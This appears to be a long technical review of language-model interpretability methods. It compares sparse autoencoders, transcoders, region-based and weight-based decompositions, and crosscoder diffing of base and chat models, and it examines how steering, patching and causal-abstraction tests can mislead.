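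In a final comparison, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple correction to the output. This changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore make no difference to the model's behaviour. But the neurons had an advantage, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders learn only to match the MLP's output.

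### Regions instead of directions

ICA, SAEs and transcoders all describe an activation as a sum of directions that mean the same thing everywhere in the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, dropped this assumption. They used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s that divides the space into overlapping regions and gives each region its own directions:

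x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and z gives the activation's position along them. An activation near a border can belong partly to more than one region. The group fitted the method to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions.

One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction. Moving an activation towards its centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving it along one of the region's directions promoted "television" and "series". Another region contains little besides the word "National" in various contexts. MFA describes an activation by its region and its offset from that region's centre, where an SAE would add up many separate latents. Any rotation of a region's ten directions fits the data equally well,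 so Shafran and colleagues interpret only the subspace that the ten span, not the individual directions.

The map still depends on the settings. With more regions, each one becomes narrower, much as latents do in larger dictionaries. A region also doesn't necessarily correspond to a whole concept. For 61% of the regions checked, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme, and "emotions" was spread over several regions for happiness, surprise and so on. But with the same tool and settings, Gemma's regions tended to be about particular words and Llama's about broad topics, so this difference probably comes from the models.

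Bhalla and colleagues showed that prototype-based tools need a separate prototype for every combination of concepts. MFA may partly avoid this, because it could give each weekday a region and represent colour as variation within that region.

Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of an average MFA description was interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. However, they judged the two tools by different standards. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its public label, written by someone else, was relevant to the passage. An MFA offset counted if people could see a theme shared by the activation's nearest neighbours but not by distant points in the region. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor public labels rather than the latents.

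A benchmark on locating information gave a fairer comparison. It tests whether researchers can isolate and change one fact, such as the continent a city is in, using only the units a tool provides. On Gemma, MFA scored 85.7% for continents, SAEs 71.7% and PCA 70.0%. MFA also beat both on languages and countries, and it beat them on Llama as well. Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA on the benchmark's own training examples and took the other scores from earlier work, so MFA may have had an advantage here too.

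In a variation on this test, the group allowed only the centres of regions and not the local directions. The scores for continents, languages and countries barely changed, but on a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, Gemma's score fell from 80% to 39%. Gemma seems to store some information in which region an activation falls in and some in its position within that region. A tool restricted to centres would miss much of the information stored in the position.

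### Decomposing the weights

Another option is to set activations aside as the thing to be rebuilt and take apart the weights, which are the same for every input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u. The parts and a small correction term add up exactly to W. The goal of training is to find parts such that only a few are needed on any given input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output. To enforce this, a search procedure repeatedly looks for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal changes the output most.

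A transcoder's weights, by contrast, need not resemble the model's. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, illustrates the difference with a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each handle a smaller group of inputs. The parts of a weight decomposition must add up to the original matrix, so extra narrow copies would make the sum wrong.

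Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They gave their method between half and four times its usual number of parts, and each time it used only 6,500 to 7,000 of them. When they increased the size of transcoders from 4,000 to 32,000 latents, nearly all the new latents came into use. This is some of the best evidence that the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries is an artifact, because a different method applied to the same model left the extra parts unused. Those 7,000 parts may still not be the model's true ones, since the method could find different parts in each run but use a similar number.

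In other respects the two tools performed about equally. The weight decomposition initially gave better predictions for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the tools for the same goal. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training. The unneeded parts also did more harm than the theory allows. When the researchers gave the damaging search 160 steps instead of 20, the model's predictions changed 30 times as much. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable.

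Other researchers got much worse results from Bushnaq and colleagues' method on a larger model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split the model uses. Their method splits the weights while learning a dictionary of activations, and ties each part of the weights to one latent. They compared the two methods on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B with an intruder test, in which a language model sees four examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to identify the odd one out. Their method scored 0.62, and Bushnaq and colleagues' scored 0.20, which is what guessing would give.

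The failure may not be general, because Cao and colleagues applied both methods to a single matrix in a deep model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all of a small model. But the method that scored better uses the assumptions of an SAE, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of their approach. If such a method and an SAE find the same concept, their agreement is weaker evidence than the difference between analyzing weights and analyzing activations suggests.

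### Agreement on Reddit posts

SAEs can agree well with much simpler tools. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used one of OpenAI's embedding models to turn each post into a list of numbers, then trained an SAE on these lists, with 128 latents, of which four were active per post. They repeated the analysis with k-means, which sorts posts into clusters, and with PCA, using 64 directions and treating the two ends of each as separate units.

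Dai and colleagues compared the tools using each unit's activity across all the posts. Two units matched if their activity was more similar than expected after randomly shuffling the posts. One unit could match several.

| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE latents that split or merge | SAE latents without a match | Other tool's units without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 | 8 |
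| k-means | 83 | 39 | 6 | 10 |

Topics that mattered to the study, such as using ChatGPT for therapy, appeared with SAEs, PCA and k-means. Dai and colleagues conclude that their findings reflect stable structure in the data and not a peculiarity of SAEs. This is convincing for the main topics, because PCA and k-means have no sparsity penalty and make quite different errors.

The result is weaker evidence about concepts inside a language model. An embedding model places texts on similar subjects close together, and 128 units can capture only broad themes, so most of the agreement reflects what people post on Reddit. A comparison this coarse would not detect any of the disputed cases, such as a latent for "starts with L" that skips "lion".

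The standard for a match was also low. With four of 128 latents active per post, an average latent fires on about 3% of posts. If two units simply switched on or off, and each fired on a random 3% of posts, the cosine similarity of their activity would be about 0.03. Two such units that shared a tenth of their posts would have a similarity of 0.10, well above the shuffled data, although nine-tenths of the posts that activated one would not activate the other. PCA's units are active on far more posts, so the exact threshold was different, but exceeding it still shows only that two units are related.

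### How the choice of match changes the verdict

The comparison of ICA with SAEs matched features by their directions, and the Reddit study matched them by their patterns of activity. These criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that a model has perpendicular directions for "French" and "question", and that every French passage in the data is a question and every question is in French. A latent for "French" and a latent for "question" would fire on the same passages, yet their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0. Conversely, two latents can have the same direction but different thresholds, so that one fires on 30% of tokens and the other on 3%.

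Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. One ICA direction in GPT-2 responds to the word "after". Its nearest SAE latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.44, below the usual threshold, but that latent is the most active in the SAE on the token where the ICA direction is strongest. In the least similar pairs that Liu and Han list, the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the ICA direction's strongest token. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a latent and a neuron that both respond to the same position within a line of text, although their weights don't match. They also found that neuron-aligned latents typically fire only about a third as often as the corresponding neurons.

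Matching a latent to a neuron by its decoder alone can also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected latents whose decoder direction closely matched a neuron's output direction, regardless of their encoder rows. For 29% of those that fired often enough to test, the neuron's activity poorly predicted when the latent fired. When the encoder row also matched, the neuron usually predicted the latent almost perfectly.

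The right criterion depends on the claim. A claim that two tools found the same step in a model's computation requires their directions to match, because later layers read an activation by its directions. Similar activity is enough for a claim about which topics occur in a set of texts. It therefore supports the Reddit study's conclusions, but it would not show that PCA and the SAE had found the same directions.

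Matching by meaning usually amounts to comparing labels, which adds the labeller's errors to those of the tools. Liu and Han labelled one ICA direction in Gemma "female-centered narrative". The nearest SAE latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement". This latent's activation was 99.5 on a cheerful sentence about a woman's passion for books, travel and beauty. It fell to 77 when Liu and Han made the subject a man, and to about 41 for a man passionate about cars and football. All three sentences are equally encouraging, so the public label was at least incomplete, and the two tools' results were more similar than the labels suggested.

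## A false discovery traced to the tool: concepts that seemed new after chat training

When two tools give different results, researchers usually can't tell which one is at fault. But in one well-documented case, they found thousands of latents that seemed to belong only to a chat model and traced most of them to a single term in the tool's loss.

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests. Researchers want to know what this chat training changes inside the model, partly because it can introduce unwanted behaviour such as flattery.

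### Latents without a base direction

A crosscoder's encoder takes the activations of the base and chat models on the same text and computes one list of latents. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. If chat training created a concept, the base model's activations would not contain it, so the latent's base direction would be useless and should shrink to zero.

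Lindsey and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with 1 million latents. The latents fell into three obvious clusters by the relative lengths of their two directions. Most had two directions of similar length. Between 4,000 and 5,000 had almost no base direction, and about as many had almost no chat direction. They took the two smaller clusters as signs of features that the model had learned or forgotten during the extra training, but they called the results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the latents in those clusters.

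Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three clusters in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 seemed specific to the chat model. The clusters therefore weren't peculiar to Claude, but the replication used the same kind of loss, so it could not show whether the loss produced them.

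### How the penalty removes a direction

The loss for one piece of text is

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

Here zⱼ is the strength of latent j, bⱼ is its base direction and cⱼ is its chat direction. The last term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look new.

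They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that both models represent a concept, with a strength of 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. One latent stands for it, with z = 1, so the length of each direction is the amount that the crosscoder rebuilds. Let λ = 2. If the base direction has length B, the base model's share of the loss is

(1 − B)² + 2B = 1 + B²

This is lowest when B = 0. The chat model's share, (3 − C)² + 2C, is lowest when C = 2. Training therefore removes the base direction completely, even though the base model represents the concept a third as strongly as the chat model. In this simplified case, the base direction disappears whenever the concept's strength in the base model is at most λ/2.

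The result depends on adding the two lengths separately. If the penalty treated b and c as one long vector, with length √(B² + C²), the best solution would be about B = 0.68 and C = 2.05, which keeps the ratio of 1 to 3. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the lengths separately encourages one-sided latents, and that using the combined length does not produce them. The gaps between the three clusters are therefore poor evidence that concepts themselves fall into three kinds.

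The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose a shared latent has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with a strength of 2. The penalty would be 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4, and the reconstruction would be identical, so the loss is the same for both options.

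Decoupling can even save space in the dictionary. For example, both models might represent apologies in some of the same contexts, but only the chat model might do so in refusals and only the base model in fiction. Describing this accurately would take three latents: one for the shared cases and one for each model's extra cases. Two latents, one for each model, can do the same job with the same training loss. The "chat-only" latent would then reflect a real difference in when the models use the concept, but chat training would not have created the concept.

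### Looking for the concept in the base model

To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a method called latent scaling. It takes a latent's contribution to the chat model's activations and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β zⱼcⱼ − x_base‖²

where the sum runs over many pieces of text. They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, and then take the ratio

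ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the concept is nearly absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 2 to the chat reconstruction. The best multiples are 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, so their ratio ν is 1/3. This is the correct ratio of the concept's strengths, even though the base direction has length zero.

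The method can also distinguish the two causes. If the base direction shrank, the concept should still be in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. If the latent decoupled, the concept should be in the part that other latents rebuilt. Minder and colleagues therefore calculated one ratio from the reconstruction errors and another from the reconstructions.

They applied this test to a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a latent chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and 3,176 latents qualified. Of these, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6 and counted as false, which left 1,044.

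This is a lenient standard, since the latent in the example would pass with a ratio of 1/3. Only 201 of the crosscoder's latents scored below 0.4, and only 13 below 0.2. The number of new concepts therefore depends heavily on how much of a trace in the base model one tolerates.

Both predicted errors occurred. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. The researchers also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. So in many cases the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

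Minder and colleagues then tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained. By the new cutoff, it had 265 chat-only latents, and 17.7% of them had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the range for shared latents. The error ratios were even higher than in the first crosscoder, so shrinkage was common in this one too. Some of the latents clearly belonged to the chat model.

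### The same comparison without the L1 penalty

BatchTopK does not penalize the lengths of the directions, so it does not push a short but useful base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because only a limited number of latents can be active, and a pair of one-sided latents uses two of those places where a shared latent uses one.

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same number of latents and about the same number active per token. They repeated the comparison on other models, including two pairs whose extra training covered only reasoning or medicine.

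| Models compared | L1: one-sided latents | Of these, false | BatchTopK: one-sided latents | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |

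BatchTopK's low error rate could mean only that it marks very few latents as new. In the last two rows it marked none, so it could not have marked any wrongly. But on Gemma's base and chat models it produced more latents that passed the stricter tests, with 979 scoring below 0.4 and 301 below 0.2.

Many of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. One responds when a user says something false. Its activation was about 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that shrinkage and decoupling affected most also had the lowest label scores, which may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found so many of theirs hard to interpret.

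Minder and colleagues also tested whether one-sided latents affected the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the latents contain what chat training changed, adding them should reduce this divergence.

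The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the most one-sided directions from each crosscoder and compared the more one-sided half with the other half. With BatchTopK, adding the more one-sided half closed 50% of the gap over nine early tokens of each response, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, the more one-sided half did about the same as the other half or worse. But when they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

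With all latents added, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap on those tokens, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models about as well as BatchTopK had. The mistake was to treat the length of the base direction as evidence of whether a concept was new.

### Why researchers could find the cause

Minder and colleagues could identify the suspected mechanism from the loss, a short formula. They used the mechanism to predict where in the base model's activations the missing concepts would be. They could then repeat the analysis with a tool that lacked the mechanism, much as Nanninga compared cells with and without the fixative that produced mesosomes.

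Researchers usually lack such a second tool. Chanin and colleagues, for example, had no SAE without feature absorption to compare with the others. ICA has no sparsity penalty, but it differs from an SAE in so many other ways that when the two disagree, researchers can't tell which difference is responsible.

The comparison was still not perfectly controlled, because the directions started with a length of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one. Each crosscoder needed a suitable starting length to train well. Since the disputed measure is a length, this difference could have affected the counts. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because latent scaling found the supposedly missing concepts in the base model's own activations.

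That check was possible because a claim that a concept is missing from the base model can be disproved by finding the concept there. No such check exists for a claim that a latent matches one of the model's own features.

### What a BatchTopK crosscoder can miss

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Suppose that a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If only one can be active, BatchTopK picks the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. They got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their tests did not increase.

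Competition for places in the dictionary may also affect what one-sided latents represent. In L1 crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. They reproduced the difference in firing rates with planted features when the dictionary had roughly as many latents as features, but the difference disappeared when there were far more latents than features. Their explanation is that a latent useful to only one model has to cover more cases to be worth including in the dictionary.

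Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), who had also worked on the BatchTopK study, soon questioned whether crosscoders were the best tool for comparing the two models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. What the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it had missed a good deal that mattered to behaviour. But an SAE trained on differences can't by itself distinguish a new concept from a strengthened one, because a concept that rises from 0 to 2 and one that rises from 1 to 3 both produce a difference of 2.

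Another remedy is to reserve some latents for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Their version recovered more of the 102 than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety checks, where missing something is worse than a false alarm. But a reserved latent has no direction in the other model by design, so the missing direction is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. For real models, the researchers therefore tested separately whether a latent's effect on behaviour could be transferred to the other model.

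Small changes are especially easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models that had been given narrow extra training, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found the change in about half of the models or fewer, while a version trained to emphasise differences found it in all ten. As a control, the paper applied the new version to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The base direction's share of the combined length should then be 0.5, and it fell between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, since identical models compute identical activations for the same text. Two models that differ only in some irrelevant way would be a harder test.

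New designs can also bring new artifacts. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a crosscoder that replaces single latents with blocks of several numbers, so that one block can represent a concept with more than one dimension. In a test with planted features, the crosscoder often put a feature from only one model into the same block as a feature from only the other. This is possible because each model's decoder can use different numbers in the block, whereas an ordinary latent has a single strength that scales both of its directions. A researcher who checked only whether both decoders used the block could mistake two separate features for one shared concept.

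## Experiments that intervene on a reported concept

A researcher can also test a latent by changing it and watching what the model writes. If raising a latent labelled "coffee" makes the model write about coffee, and suppressing it makes the model avoid the subject, then the label seems right and the model seems to use the latent's direction. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe how Anthropic researchers relied on this argument when they turned latents up and down to verify their labels.

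The argument has some force because most labels are based on the text that activates a latent, without regard to the latent's effect on the model's output, so a label may not match that effect. Similarly, Hacking trusted microscopes partly because biologists could inject fluid into a cell and watch it arrive.

### How steering and ablation work

Steering sets a latent to a chosen strength while the model runs. The researcher encodes the activation x, keeps the reconstruction error x − x̂, changes latent j from its current strength zⱼ to a new value α, decodes the result and adds the error back. The decoder only adds up directions, so everything except latent j cancels out:

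x_new = x + (α − zⱼ) dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the latent's direction. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), latent C had direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0. Setting its strength to 5 gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). Ablation is the same operation with α = 0. Ablating latent A, which had direction (1, 0) and strength 3, gives (0, 4).

The formula uses only one direction from the dictionary, so a steering experiment tests only that direction. Anyone who found the same direction by another method would get much the same result.

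Steering shows what a direction can do, while ablation shows whether the model needs it on a given input. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the ablated part, because other parts of the network can compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this "hydra effect". Strong steering may produce an effect that never occurs in normal use, for example by moving an activation off the curved surface on which a concept lies.

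### How well latents steer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE latents with simpler ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

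score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by producing nonsense that contains the concept.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). SAEs were not competitive and also did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Difference-in-means needed only 144 examples per concept.

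The success of prompting is weak evidence about whether latents match the model's features, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference-in-means result is a bigger problem for the claim that they match, because a direction computed from a few labelled examples produced the labelled effect more reliably than the latent with that label. But the benchmark didn't test whether the labels were correct, and a wrong label would give a low score even to a latent that matches a feature.

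In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to law. They took two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents, and measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent fired. For each latent, they found the tag that this share best predicted, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steered with each of these latents at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the others to score it.

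On several forums, the relabelled latents steered about as well as the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. They still did worse than prompting overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the points for including the concept. One selection step used an estimate of how well each latent would steer, but leaving it out made only a modest difference, so labels based on when a latent fires were often enough to predict what it does. This is good evidence that some labelled latents have the effects their labels suggest.

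The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics, so those topics were probably easier. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The 50 latents tested were the best matches out of 131,000, all for fairly common tags, so they do not show how a typical latent behaves. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage".

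### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers. The basic claims held up. A coffee latent in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered, and with coffee when they turned the latent up. When they turned it down, the model no longer ended a sentence about part of a Swedish breakfast with "Arabica coffee".

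Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The latent apparently represents the letters "coff". In this case, the intervention was useful because it confirmed that the label was wrong. Similarly, suppressing a latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences removed the word "exposure" from a text on photography.

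Other results were harder to interpret. With a tennis latent at strength 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and the text didn't mention tennis. At strength 2, the text discussed tennis, then moved on to other sports. The direction may promote sport in general as well as tennis, or the small push may just have led to a different continuation. One sample of text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

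Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in the early ones, and had little effect in the late ones. Three latents in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects. These cases show that a successful demonstration at one strength and in one context is weak evidence about other strengths and contexts. Ronge and colleagues present them as examples and not as a survey, so they can't be used to estimate how often steering fails.

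### An effect through an unused pathway

Even a reliable effect doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, one computes

x_patched = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

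Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The first number does not affect any later layer. The second is 0 on every normal input, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the first number between the two activations has no effect on the output, and copying the second only replaces 0 with 0.

Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The positions of A and B along it are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1):

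(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens on normal inputs, and the output changes. The change comes from the dormant direction, which can affect the output but carries no information. The diagonal combines it with a disconnected direction, which carries the difference between A and B but has no effect. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model stores that difference along the diagonal and acts on it.

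This can happen in real models. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences that it had to complete with a name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the right answer is "Mary". They searched an MLP, and separately the residual stream (the list of numbers passed from layer to layer), for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the relevant later steps.

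| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Loss with the ignored part removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

A loss of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Most of the effect in the MLP depended on the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

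Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", arguing that such directions are facts about how the network works and that a good method should find them. They also thought the experimental evidence was weak. They argued that a method has found nothing if its patch changes only 4.2% of answers, and that a large loss of preference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost half its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a job, so one part that shifts the preference halfway is still important.

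In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects plainly faithful directions. Their example was a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The third number therefore carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But they calculated that when they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, patching raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

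This calculation depends on whether the remaining part of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled. Its length is about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. But after rescaling, the patch gives the hidden numbers (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so no effect is lost. However, the supposedly illusory direction in this network would also pass the rescaled test, so the toy example can't show whether the test works.

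The reply has a point about wording, since the direction does have the effect. But a claim that the model uses a concept is about normal inputs, and the result with random weights shows that a search can find an effective direction even in a part that has learned nothing. SAEs are probably less vulnerable to this than methods that search for effects, because they learn to reconstruct activations, to which a dormant direction contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues also recommend working in the residual stream, where Jørgensen and Hansen steered. Strong steering could still activate a pathway that normal text never uses.

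### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a model solves a task with a proposed algorithm, which means testing the whole algorithm and not just one concept. They learn a reversible map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. Then they swap the value of one variable between two inputs, map the result back to activations, and check whether the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

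Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
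- The network solves the task.

A flexible map can work like a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can assign to each swap an activation that happens to make the network give the required answer, in which case the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

Their experiments, which went further than the theorem, used the task with the two names and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Requiring the map to be linear prevented this. For the largest model, linear maps came close to full accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

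Allowing only linear maps protects against false matches, but it amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it, and a researcher who then allows more flexible maps loses that protection. Using the success of linear maps as evidence that the model's features are linear would also be circular. Sutter and colleagues find the match between linear maps and the model's ability suggestive, but admit they can't justify that intuition formally.

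Testing on new cases helps, but they have to differ from the training cases in the right way. The maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but the nonlinear map failed when none of the test names had appeared in training, as one would expect of something like a lookup table.

Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent only adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the model's activations, so it can't hide an algorithm the way a nonlinear map can. This safeguard depends on the same linearity assumption as the SAE.

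### Other directions that would have the same effect

Intervention can test whether a latent's direction affects a model's output, which observation alone cannot do. A latent might fire on every passage about coffee even if no later layer uses its direction, in which case steering along that direction would not change the output. If the output does change as expected from the latent's label, the direction has an effect, but other directions may have the same effect.

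Suppose later layers measure how much a text is about coffee by r·x, where x is the activation and r is a direction of length 1. Adding another direction d of length 1 with strength α raises this number by α(r·d). A strength of 10 raises it by 10 if d is identical to r, and a strength of 20 does the same if the cosine similarity of d and r is only 0.5. A researcher who tunes the strength separately for each direction could therefore get equally convincing coffee texts from both. The worse direction also changes the activation in ways unrelated to coffee, but this affects the scores only if it spoils the text. This may help explain why SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values did as well as fully trained ones on Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

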